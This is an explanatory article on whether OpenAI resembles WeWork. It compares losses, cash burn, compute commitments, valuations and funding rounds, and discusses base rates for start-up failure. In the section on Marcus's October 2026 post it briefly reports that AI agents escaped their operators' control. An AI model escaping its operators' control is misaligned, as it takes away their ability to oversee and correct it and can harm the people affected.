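# The comparison of OpenAI with WeWork as an argument about AI hype

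## What happened at WeWork, and who compared OpenAI with it?

The WeWork comparison is the claim that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, resembles the office-rental company WeWork and may end as it did. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019 but only $8 billion that October, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. The comparison's best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who has long criticised the kind of AI that OpenAI builds. Marcus and others use it to argue that the story used to justify OpenAI's losses and valuation will not survive scrutiny.

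A comparison of OpenAI with WeWork depends much more on how WeWork made and lost money than on its founder's antics, though people tend to remember the company for those.

### Long leases and short memberships

Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded WeWork in New York in 2010. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the company leased floors, and later whole buildings, from landlords. It renovated them and packed in desks at about fifty square feet per customer, a fifth of what a traditional office gives each employee. It rented out the desks and private offices on flexible terms, starting at $150 a month. Any profit had to come from the gap between the rent it paid and the rents it collected.

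WeWork's weak point was that its customers could leave long before its leases ended. Its American leases ran for about 15 years on average, so if demand for desks fell, it would lose income but still owe the same rent. At the end of June 2019, it owed landlords at least $47.2 billion in future payments over the life of the leases. Customers had signed binding commitments worth only $4 billion, according to Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO*.

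Renting out furnished offices was not new, as Regus, now IWG, had done it since 1989. The New York Review of Books cites a Harvard Business School analysis which found that in 2019 Regus was ahead of WeWork on most measures but was valued at nearly $4 billion, less than a tenth of WeWork's valuation. The gap in valuation was largely due to what investors thought they were buying. Neumann presented WeWork as a technology "platform" and avoided calling it a real estate company, because software can take on new users at little extra cost, while a building has room for a limited number of desks. In 2014, two analysts at the fund manager Fidelity pointed out that the buildings limited WeWork's revenue, but their bosses invested anyway.

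### From $47 billion to bankruptcy

A company's valuation is its total worth implied by the price investors last paid for its shares. A single buyer can set it, and WeWork more or less had only one. In 2017, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, decided to invest $4.4 billion within twenty minutes of meeting Neumann. In 2018 he promised another $20 billion. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, the largest investors in Son's technology fund, refused to back the deal, SoftBank's share price fell, and Son cut the offer to $2 billion. That purchase, in January 2019, valued WeWork at $47 billion.

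WeWork needed more cash than that, so it prepared an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. American law requires a company to file a prospectus first, on a form called an S-1, disclosing its finances and risks. WeWork published its prospectus on August 14, 2019, and outsiders could read its accounts for the first time. WeWork reported these figures:

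| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $436 million | $886 million | $1,822 million |
| Operating loss | $396 million | $932 million | $1,691 million |
| Net loss | $430 million | $933 million | $1,927 million |
| Net loss borne by WeWork's own shareholders | $430 million | $884 million | $1,611 million |

The operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, before financing and investment items. The net loss includes everything, even accounting changes that involve no cash. The last row shows why published accounts of WeWork disagree about 2018. Outside investors, mainly SoftBank, owned part of the operations in China, Japan and the wider Pacific region and bore part of the losses there. WTVR (2019) included the investors' share when it gave a loss of $1.9 billion for the year; without that share, the loss was $1.6 billion. For the same reason, two different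 net losses reported for the first half of 2019 are both correct: $904 million in Axios and $690 million in *WeWork’s IPO Filing Reveals Revenue Growth and Cash Burn* (Baker and Huet, 2019).

WeWork's open locations made no surplus in 2018 once depreciation is counted, so spending on growth does not fully explain its losses. Running them cost $1.52 billion, less than revenue, but that figure leaves out $314 million of depreciation, the yearly charge for the wearing out of fittings and equipment. Head-office salaries were a further expense, as was the $1.2 billion spent on opening new sites, marketing and entering new markets. The operating loss grew roughly in line with revenue, equalling 91% of it in 2016, 93% in 2018 and 89% in the first half of 2019, according to WeWork's prospectus.

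The net loss for that half-year was much smaller than the operating loss, at 59% of revenue, because WeWork had interest and other income from outside the business of renting desks. That income included a $470 million item whose origin Axios could not identify on the day. The operating loss is therefore a better starting point for comparing WeWork with another company.

A loss-making company can keep operating as long as someone replaces the cash it burns, meaning the cash it uses in a period beyond what it takes in. WeWork held $2.47 billion in cash in June 2019 and had lined up a loan of as much as $6 billion, but the loan depended on the IPO. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, WeWork's lawyers at Skadden (2019) said the company expected the loan and the proceeds of the share sale to supply new capital "upon the completion of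 the Offering".

The IPO failed within weeks. On August 30, SEC staff had written to Neumann about a chart in the prospectus that seemed to show locations breaking even before they opened to members, and asked how many mature locations made a profit. Besides the losses, investors worried that Neumann held twenty votes per share, that he part-owned buildings WeWork rented, and that his wife was to help choose his successor. WeWork had also paid $5.9 million for his trademark on the word "We", though he returned the money in September. By the middle of that month, people were discussing a valuation of around $10 billion. WeWork gave up the IPO, and Neumann resigned as chief executive on September 24. In October, SoftBank put in $3 billion and bought another $3 billion of shares from existing holders, at a valuation of $8 billion. Neumann left with $1.1 billion in cash and a $500 million loan.

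In 2020 Son called his investment in WeWork "foolish" and cut his valuation of the company to $2.9 billion (Fortune, 2023). The pandemic closed offices. WeWork went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, but in August 2023 it warned of "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue. On November 6, 2023, it filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts. WeWork canceled or amended hundreds of leases and came out of bankruptcy in 2024, smaller and under new owners, and it still rents desks.

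### The comparison from 2023 to 2026

The August 2023 warning prompted Business Insider's *WeWork could head to the scrapyard of American dreams* (2023), which may be the first article to compare WeWork with the AI boom. It described the company as "a stark warning" for AI investors. It mentioned OpenAI only in passing, as a recipient of billions of dollars from Microsoft. It mainly criticized the many startups that were raising money on the word "AI", some with no revenue. It acknowledged that AI companies mostly sell software subscriptions, which it called a proven and lucrative business.

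Marcus wrote about OpenAI itself in November 2023, after its board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and before it was clear whether the staff would stay. The investment firm Thrive Capital had reportedly been about to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Marcus argued that OpenAI had never been worth that much. He wrote that its value lay in its staff, and that 750 engineers, even at $10 million each, come to $7.5 billion. He argued that competitors had reproduced much of its work within months, so it had no "moat", the investors' word for a lasting advantage over competitors. By his account, it had a billion or two dollars in revenue, much of it from customers who were only experimenting, and its models were expensive to run. He also wrote that nobody had solved hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, and that a nonprofit board with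 a safety mission would always be at odds with investors who wanted a return.

The post makes the same kind of argument that sank WeWork's IPO, that ordinary, easily copied assets had a price only a promise could support, but it does not name WeWork. Marcus now dates the comparison to 2023. *OpenAI is probably toast*, his post from early 2026, gives the date as "late 2023", and in July 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote on X of "my 2023 projection". Several searches have found no text from 2023 in which he mentions WeWork. He may have done so in a passing remark, and his November 2023 post leaves little doubt about what he thought of the price. But so far, the only evidence that he compared OpenAI with WeWork in 2023 is his own later statements.

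Marcus made the comparison explicitly in March 2024, in a reply on X to the AI author Carlos Perez, and returned to it in his newsletter in August. Several senior people had left OpenAI by then, and its president, Greg Brockman, had just gone on extended leave. Marcus wrote that OpenAI "could wind up being seen as the WeWork of AI". He cited its operating losses, staff costs, poor morale and the absence of GPT-5, as well as competitors' progress, Meta's decision to give similar technology away, and Microsoft's deals with other AI companies. He asked whether OpenAI could earn enough to justify a valuation of $80 billion, and whether it could raise money at a higher valuation when its cash ran out. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2024) quoted the passage on August 6 in *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?* He thought the comparison overstated but took the financial argument seriously.

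Investors answered the second of Marcus's questions in October 2024, when they funded OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, but that does not settle the first. WeWork's valuation also rose until the year it collapsed, so a higher valuation is weak evidence against someone who thinks investors are mistaken.

In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) called OpenAI "the apotheosis of a trend" that rose with Uber and WeWork. American interest rates stayed near zero for years after the 2008 financial crisis, and investors with few other places to earn a return backed companies for their scale and grand stories without asking much about profit. Merchant's best evidence is that Altman told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue" and would ask its future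 AI to find a way. Altman meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. Merchant argued that the promise of AGI took the place of a business plan.

That claim is about OpenAI's origins and doesn't help much in predicting its future. Uber has a similar background, lost money for years while making a similar pitch, and survived.

Marcus returned to the comparison in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that, as he put it in The Spectator Australia, had cost roughly a fiftieth as much to train as earlier ones. The newsletter *Garbage Day* picked up his line that OpenAI might some day look like the WeWork of AI, and Belshaw, in *It’s possible that OpenAI may some day been seen as the WeWork*, passed it on the same week. The fullest version of the argument is in Marcus (2025), in *The 8 things most people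 missed about DeepSeek*. If everyone works from the same playbook and nobody has a moat, prices fall towards zero and the companies that sell the models cannot earn back what they spend. Son now came into it directly. He was reportedly about to put up to $25 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of up to $340 billion, and Marcus wrote that this would look either brilliant or like a blunder on a par with Son's "$4 billion investment in WeWork at $47 billion". (The details are slightly off. Son's $4.4 billion went in during 2017 at about $20 billion, and the $47 billion price belongs to the $2 billion of 2019.)

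OpenAI and WeWork share an investor, Masayoshi Son's SoftBank, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI. Son also put $20 million into the Chinese retailer Alibaba in 2000, and that stake grew to be worth around $150 billion.

By early 2026 Marcus thought the moment was "drawing close". Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, had pulled back from a pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and SoftBank's finance chief had declined to commit to more. Other writers have also made the comparison, including Morris in *OpenAI is Just WeWork With Extra Steps* and Poleg in *Is OpenAI the New WeWork?*. Poleg's answer was "probably worse, but possibly much better".

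In the latest version of the comparison, *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, published on October 13, 2026, Marcus (2026) applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In May people had talked of OpenAI going public at a trillion dollars. Since then, he wrote, Chinese models that anyone can download had forced a price war, OpenAI had cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion, AI agents that escaped their operators' control had raised the prospect of lawsuits, and an appeals court had ruled against AI developers on copyright. Most of these pressures affect every lab, whereas in 2024 nearly all his reasons had concerned OpenAI in particular, and one of them was a competitor's success. The argument that the whole industry is overpriced is a separate one, because OpenAI could turn out to be the WeWork of AI even if the industry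 as a whole were not overpriced.

### What "the WeWork of AI" could mean

Marcus's phrase could be right in three different ways. It could mean that OpenAI will run out of money and have to seek bankruptcy protection. It could mean that OpenAI's valuation will collapse once the public can read its accounts, though the company may well survive. Or it could mean that people will come to regard OpenAI as an emblem of hype, whatever its finances look like.

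WeWork met all of these descriptions, but at different times. Opinion turned against the company within weeks of the prospectus, and its valuation had fallen by more than 80% by October 2019. It took four more years and a pandemic for WeWork to go bankrupt, and even then it kept operating. Someone who predicted in early 2019 that WeWork was wildly overpriced and would go bankrupt within three years would have been right only about the price.

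Taken literally, "seen as" makes this a claim about people's opinion of OpenAI. That reading is the easiest to satisfy, because plenty of people already see OpenAI that way, and the hardest to check. Most of Marcus's reasoning is about whether earnings can justify OpenAI's valuation and whether the next investor will pay more. In his early 2026 post, which comes closest to predicting bankruptcy, he wrote that OpenAI was "toast" if venture capital dried up and that it would probably need a government bailout.

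He has usually hedged this prediction. In August 2024 he said it "could" happen, in January 2025 he presented it as one of two possibilities, and in October 2026 he posed it as a question in a title. In July 2026, however, he remembered his projection as saying that people "would someday" view OpenAI this way. He set no date in any of these statements, so OpenAI's survival through any particular year cannot prove him wrong. He came closest in early 2026, when he said he doubted OpenAI's money would last much more than a year, but that was a guess about its reserves and set no deadline for the collapse.

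## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

David Z. Morris, a finance journalist who was at Fortune during WeWork's failed IPO, made the most detailed case for the comparison in April 2026. He argued that venture investors had propped up an absurd valuation for OpenAI, as they had for WeWork, and that it would collapse once a prospectus disclosed the real revenue. He also argued that both companies sold an ordinary product as something far grander, had a leader who deceived people and insiders who formed an odd, closed community, and used their story as a reason to keep raising huge sums. He ended by quoting Kathleen Smith of the research firm Renaissance Capital, who said of WeWork in 2019 that a company can't boast of growing faster if "for every dollar you're getting, you're losing a dollar".

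OpenAI loses more per dollar of revenue than WeWork did. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Whether this is as bad a sign as it was at WeWork depends on what OpenAI gets for the money and whether growth is reducing the losses relative to revenue.

### Losses and growth

Most of the current figures come from two reports published on December 1, 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had a third-quarter operating loss of about $13.5 billion. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) put expected cash burn at $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) combines both reports. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

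OpenAI expects to burn about $1.29 in cash for each dollar of revenue this year. That figure is not directly comparable with WeWork's 2018 operating loss of 93 cents per dollar of revenue, because cash burn and operating loss measure different things. An operating loss includes the shares a company gives its staff, which use no cash. These made up $2.6 billion of OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss. The Wall Street Journal's lower figure of $10.9 billion leaves them out, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Cash burn counts money when it is paid, so it includes a deposit on next year's computing power but not a bill that OpenAI has yet to pay.

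Net loss reflects the running of the business even less. The technology writer Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reported an operating loss of $20.9 billion for 2025 and a net loss of $38.5 billion. The main reason for the difference was a $41.6 billion charge on rights and warrants that investors held. Such rights cost more to honour as a company's value rises, so a higher valuation can increase the net loss without using any cash. The net loss was smaller than the operating loss and this charge combined because other holders bore part of the total. OpenAI's cash burn that year was only $8 billion.

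The figure $13.5 billion also appears in older articles, where it refers to a different loss. Poleg used it for OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. The 2026 figure is an operating loss for a single quarter.

| | WeWork | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.82 billion (2018) | about $35 billion (2026, expected) |
| Growth on the year before | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
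| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $0.93 (2018) | $1.60 (2025), $1.35 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Valuation | $47 billion (January 2019) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 26 | 36 |
| Cash held | $2.47 billion (June 2019) | over $100 billion (September 2026) |

OpenAI has a larger operating loss and a higher valuation per dollar of revenue than WeWork had. But the best financial argument against the comparison is that OpenAI's operating losses are shrinking relative to its revenue. It lost $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025 and $1.35 in the latest quarter. WeWork's operating loss stayed at around 90 cents per dollar of revenue even as its revenue doubled each year.

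OpenAI's cash burn has risen from about 61 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to $1.29 in 2026. It is now expected to reach $45 billion this year, up from the $25 billion OpenAI expected in February. Much of the increase comes from hardware spending and large contracts for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's report (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*).

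Growth also changes how expensive the valuation looks. If WeWork had doubled its revenue again in 2019, its $47 billion valuation would have been about 13 times that year's revenue. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is about 12 times the revenue it forecasts for 2027, so the two valuations are similar relative to revenue if OpenAI triples its revenue as forecast. To do that, it would have to grow by about 30% every quarter for a year, starting from the nearly $13 billion it expects in the fourth quarter of 2026. It expects to grow that fast in the current quarter, so the forecast isn't absurd, but it leaves little room for a slowdown. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn roughly $75 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion.

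Investors have a recent reason to doubt what OpenAI tells them. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion works out at $40 billion a year, and the fourth-quarter forecast at about $52 billion, so $50 billion was plausible and $70 billion was not. The forecast for 2026 has hardly moved, from roughly $36 billion in a July presentation to $35 billion now, so the correction is not a sign that sales collapsed.

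### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Like WeWork, OpenAI has signed long contracts while its customers remain free to leave. Earlier in 2026, it expected its compute agreements to cost about $750 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared the target of around $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February with the $856 billion in the July presentation. The later figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from the broader definition.

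The $750 billion is about 21 times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, and WeWork's $47.2 billion of future rent was about 26 times its revenue for 2018. But OpenAI's bills fall within about five years, while WeWork's American leases ran for 15 years on average. Spread evenly over those periods, OpenAI's bills come to $150 billion a year, more than four times its current revenue, and WeWork's yearly rent came to less than twice its revenue.

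WeWork's figure, however, was for payments it was legally required to make. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the public can't tell how much of the $750 billion it could cancel or postpone. A company that can postpone its orders when sales disappoint is much safer than one with a fifteen-year lease.

In July OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, $27 billion less than it had projected in May, even though it planned to spend more on compute. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. WeWork's landlords similarly paid for the buildings and collected rent for years afterwards. Partner financing keeps construction costs out of OpenAI's cash burn, but OpenAI still has to pay to use what its partners build.

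The comparison holds up best on the mismatch between fixed bills and customers who can easily leave. OpenAI has nearly 100 million paying customers, and most of its revenue now comes from businesses. Poleg argues that its customers can leave even more easily than WeWork's could, since switching from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude is far less trouble than moving into an office with a traditional lease. Many businesses have chosen Anthropic, which now earns more than OpenAI. Easy switching has so far reduced OpenAI's market share but not its revenue, which rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. WeWork's revenue was also growing fast when its IPO failed. The mismatch becomes damaging when demand falls, which OpenAI has not yet experienced.

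### What the spending buys

Carrigan thought the comparison overstated because OpenAI has a remarkable, if flawed, product, while WeWork had office space "masquerading as a disruptive innovation". This is not a strong reply by itself. Plenty of people loved WeWork's offices too, but a business depends on customers paying more than it costs to serve them.

OpenAI's customers pay more than it costs to serve them, on its audited figures. In 2025 it took in $13.07 billion and spent $7.5 billion providing its services, which left 43 cents of each dollar, up from 28 cents in 2024. WeWork's open locations had nothing left in 2018 after depreciation. The 43 cents would be lower if OpenAI books part of the cost of serving free users elsewhere, such as under marketing. Even so, the margin supports Carrigan and counts against Morris's claim that OpenAI's core business is something ordinary in disguise.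 Morris described its products as chatbots and "meme-generators" and cited a paper finding that language models couldn't do basic maths reliably. That no longer describes the best models, and businesses would be unlikely to supply most of OpenAI's revenue if it did.

The surplus doesn't cover OpenAI's other costs. The company spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue. Even without that spending, it would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, because marketing and administration cost more than the surplus.

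Poleg thinks OpenAI is worse off than WeWork in one respect, because it can't simply stop its research. Investors worried that WeWork's stylish interiors would date and need refurbishing, but AI models date much faster. Poleg's example is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which astonished people in 2022 but had several equally compelling rivals within months. WeWork could still rent out desks in an unfashionable office, whereas OpenAI loses customers when rivals offer a better model, often at a lower price.

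Poleg's other argument favours OpenAI. WeWork could never make land or construction cheaper, however much it spent on leases, but AI research might produce a breakthrough that changes the cost of all software and of every industry that depends on it. He called this a "miracle", thought it unlikely, and added that it might well happen at Google, at Anthropic or in China instead. He would not have invested in OpenAI at a valuation of nearly $500 billion.

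Poleg's choice between a miracle and failure leaves out the more modest possibility that each new model attracts enough customers to pay for itself before it goes out of date. The third quarter offers some evidence for this. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the jump, which followed a period of slower growth, to demand for OpenAI's more recent models and business products. So research can bring in revenue quickly. But the slower growth before the jump fits Poleg's warning that OpenAI has to keep producing better models to keep growing. An operating loss of $1.35 per dollar of revenue also means that the models together don't yet pay for the research and OpenAI's other expenses.

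### Investors, control and disclosure

SoftBank backed both companies, but it mattered more to WeWork, where it was almost the only buyer at the highest price. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report of December 1, which also named the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz as expected investors in OpenAI's latest round. A wider group of buyers makes the price somewhat more credible. Still, the $11 billion they had invested by then bought less than 1% of the company, and a price set by so few shares can change a lot when many more go on sale.

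OpenAI depends on Microsoft in a way that WeWork never depended on SoftBank, since Microsoft is both a major investor and a major supplier. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs and more than its revenue. According to Zitron, OpenAI also received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft that year. If all of that counted as revenue, the two investors supplied about 9% of OpenAI's total revenue. That is too little to explain OpenAI's growth, but enough that buyers of its shares should want to know what the payments were for.

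Morris's comparison of the two founders is weaker. WeWork's prospectus documented Neumann's deals with his own company over buildings and a trademark. Morris accuses Sam Altman of habitual dishonesty, relying on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow. The charge is serious if true, because investors have to rely on what Altman tells them, but it is a different fault from self-dealing, and Morris gives no comparable example of self-dealing by Altman. Neumann also had twenty votes per share, whereas OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman in 2023. He returned within days, though, so the board's power over him may be weaker in practice than on paper. Morris's evidence for a closed community is OpenAI's links with effective altruism and rationalism, two intellectual movements with a strong interest in AI, but these links have little bearing on whether customers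 will pay.

The two cases are more alike on disclosure. In April, Morris cited a report that OpenAI's finance chief doubted the company would be ready to go public in 2026 and wasn't sure its revenue growth would support its spending commitments. In December, Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors were frustrated by how opaque the company's finances were. Large losses alone are unlikely to make OpenAI's prospectus as shocking as WeWork's, because leaks have already revealed them. The contract terms are more likely to surprise people.

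### The prediction against OpenAI's record

If "the WeWork of AI" means that OpenAI will run out of money, there is little sign of it yet. OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September. Even if all the cash it expects to burn from April to December were spent in the last three months of the year, it would enter 2027 with nearly $60 billion, not counting new investment. Marcus's doubt in early 2026 that its money would last much more than a year now looks too pessimistic. So does Zitron's forecast, quoted by Carrigan in 2024, that OpenAI could survive more than two years only if it raised more money than any startup in history, made a breakthrough that drastically cut its costs, and found entirely new uses for its models. OpenAI has passed that deadline, helped by a $122 billion funding round in March 2026.

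If the July projection is right, however, OpenAI will have to raise well over $100 billion from investors or lenders by 2030, on top of what it holds. It plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The danger of bankruptcy is a few years away and depends on whether investors are still willing to fund the company then.

So far they have paid more every time. The valuation rose from the $86 billion under discussion in November 2023 to $157 billion in October 2024 and nearly $500 billion in the second half of 2025. The March 2026 round set a valuation of $852 billion, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*, and the autumn round set one of $1.25 trillion. (The $852 billion includes the money raised in that round, while the $1.25 trillion leaves it out.)

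Revenue gives some independent evidence on whether OpenAI's valuation is justified. The $86 billion valuation that Marcus rejected is only about two and a half times the revenue OpenAI expects this year, so it now looks like a bargain. OpenAI's later valuations have grown roughly in step with its revenue, at 42 times revenue in 2024, 38 times in 2025 and 36 times now. But a steady ratio offers limited reassurance, because WeWork's was also steady, at about 23 times revenue in 2017 and 26 times in early 2019.

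The autumn funding round is the first clear sign of resistance from investors. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by December it had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients were interested.

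Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), from early November, describes $11 billion as the initial part of the round. Less than a week later CNBC reported $15 billion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated that figure. In December the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion, secured in a first close. CNBC's figure probably included promises from investors who had not yet completed their purchases, though nobody has confirmed this. The lower figure is safer, and the round is short of its target on either figure.

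OpenAI's valuation has not collapsed. The company lowered its asking price, but the valuation it got was still almost 50% higher than in March. A fall as steep as WeWork's in 2019 would take it to about $213 billion, which is still above its 2024 valuation. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves, which would be a much milder outcome than a fall like WeWork's.

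The delay to OpenAI's IPO is also weaker evidence of trouble than it looks. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and at first expected to list that year, but now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told staff in August, before the funding round began, that it would become a public company in 2027, according to *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. WeWork gave up its IPO after investors had read its prospectus, whereas OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public.

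The remaining reading of the comparison is that people come to see OpenAI as an emblem of hype. Investor opinion has soured, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". Yet much of the criticism is that OpenAI compares badly with Anthropic. An investor in both companies said they did not deserve valuations within 20 per cent of each other. People who hold that view may think OpenAI is overpriced, but they still believe there is a great deal of money to be made from AI.

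## Is WeWork a good guide to OpenAI or to an AI bubble?

OpenAI shares some of WeWork's features, notably large losses and long contracts with suppliers. One also has to know what happened to other companies with those features to judge how likely OpenAI is to end the same way.

### A sample of one

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described a team, including Kahneman, that expected to write a school curriculum within two and a half years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years, because its members had thought hard about their own plan but ignored how such plans usually turn out.

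The comparable teams are a reference class, meaning past cases similar enough to a new case to forecast from. The 40% is a base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the idea into a procedure in which a forecaster chooses a reference class, works out how its members' outcomes varied, and places the new case among them. The procedure doesn't work with WeWork alone, because one company has only one outcome.

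Choosing a reference class is also harder for OpenAI than for a school curriculum. OpenAI is a loss-making start-up, a SoftBank investment, a seller of software subscriptions and a company that expects its revenue to nearly triple this year. Each of these classes has its own base rate. A narrower class would resemble OpenAI more closely but contain few companies, because very few start-ups have ever burned tens of billions of dollars a year.

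People also chose WeWork for the comparison after it had begun to fail. In 2018 a sceptic could just as easily have picked Uber, which was also losing billions with SoftBank's backing. Uber is now profitable, so people don't use it as a warning to start-ups. WeWork's failure is still evidence of how a business of this kind can go wrong, but not of how often that happens.

### Companies that lost heavily and recovered

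In *The Bear Case for OpenAI at $157 Billion*, the technology journalist Eric Newcomer (2024) recalled that WeWork, the delivery company GoPuff and the scooter-rental company Bird had spent huge sums and proved the sceptics right. But Uber, whose losses he had reported on for years, made its big business profitable.

The totals and dates below come from *The Burn Rate Hall of Fame*, an online tally of start-up losses. The operating losses come from the companies' own filings.

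| | Total net losses | Time from founding to profit | Operating loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeWork | $20.7 billion | bankrupt after 13 years | $0.91 (2016), $0.93 (2018) |
| Uber | $31.7 billion | 14 years | $0.79 (2016), $0.27 (2018) |
| Amazon | about $3 billion | 9 years | $0.31 (2000), $0.13 (2001) |

(Uber also reported a net profit for 2018, but that came from gains on businesses it had sold and stakes it held. In 2023 it made money from running the business for the first time.)

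Uber lost more than WeWork in total, so the trend in their losses, rather than the size, separates the two. Uber's and Amazon's operating losses shrank quickly relative to revenue, while WeWork's did not. OpenAI's are shrinking relative to revenue too, but they are still well above any in the table.

Uber's investors had to be patient for a long time, but Uber is not much of a precedent for the amount of money OpenAI needs. OpenAI projects that it will burn $278 billion by 2030, almost nine times Uber's total losses. Cash burn and net losses are different measures, but the gap is too big for that to matter much.

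Supporters of OpenAI have also chosen their comparisons with hindsight. Newcomer reports that Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, compared it with Facebook at a conference in 2024. OpenAI's $157 billion valuation was 13.5 times the $11.6 billion of revenue it forecast for 2025, and Facebook had gone public at 13 times its next year's revenue. OpenAI went on to beat that forecast. But Facebook was already profitable when it went public, and it is one of the most successful companies in history, so it is no more typical than WeWork. Newcomer thought the new investors were making a mistake, but so far OpenAI's valuation has risen.

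### How much a resemblance should count

An example with invented numbers shows why some resemblances matter much more than others. Suppose investors invest heavily in 1,000 loss-making start-ups and 200 of them collapse, a base rate of 20%. Of the companies that collapse, 90% have large losses, but so do 75% of those that survive. A rarer warning sign appears in 60% of the companies that collapse and only 15% of the survivors.

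| Invented numbers | Companies that collapse (200) | Companies that survive (800) | Chance of collapse, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large losses | 180 | 600 | 180 out of 780, or about 23% |
| Rarer warning sign | 120 | 120 | 120 out of 240, or 50% |

Someone who learns that a company has large losses should therefore raise their estimate of its chance of collapse only from 20% to about 23%, because large losses are nearly as common among companies that survive as among those that fail. The rarer sign is four times as common among the failures, so seeing it should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

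Nobody has counted how often WeWork's features appear in companies that failed and in companies that survived, so deciding which ones predict failure is a matter of judgement. Large losses and SoftBank's money are weak signs, since Uber had both and survived. Founder control is also a weak sign. It worried WeWork's investors, but it is common at successful technology companies such as Google and Meta.

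The mismatch between long leases and short memberships is more serious. It makes a fall in demand dangerous, though not more likely. Regus, WeWork's older rival, put its American business into Chapter 11 in 2003, after the dot-com crash had cut demand for desks while its rents stayed the same. But Regus recovered, and hotels operate with a similar mismatch for decades.

Three other features of WeWork look more like the rarer sign. Its open locations made no profit after depreciation, its operating loss grew as fast as its revenue, and it needed the proceeds of a share sale within months. A company in that position can't become profitable by growing and has no time to change its business. OpenAI isn't in that position at present. It earns more from its customers than it spends serving them, its operating loss is falling relative to revenue, and it isn't short of cash, though it is burning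 cash faster than before.

Most of what OpenAI has in common with WeWork was also true of companies that survived. That is a reason to put OpenAI's chance of collapse not far above the base rate for similar companies, but it doesn't help estimate that rate.

### From one company to a sector

If OpenAI collapsed, that wouldn't show that investors had overpriced AI companies in general. WeWork is a poor precedent for a wider crash, because its troubles in 2019 mostly hurt its own investors and staff. Other start-ups kept raising money, and people kept renting offices until the pandemic.

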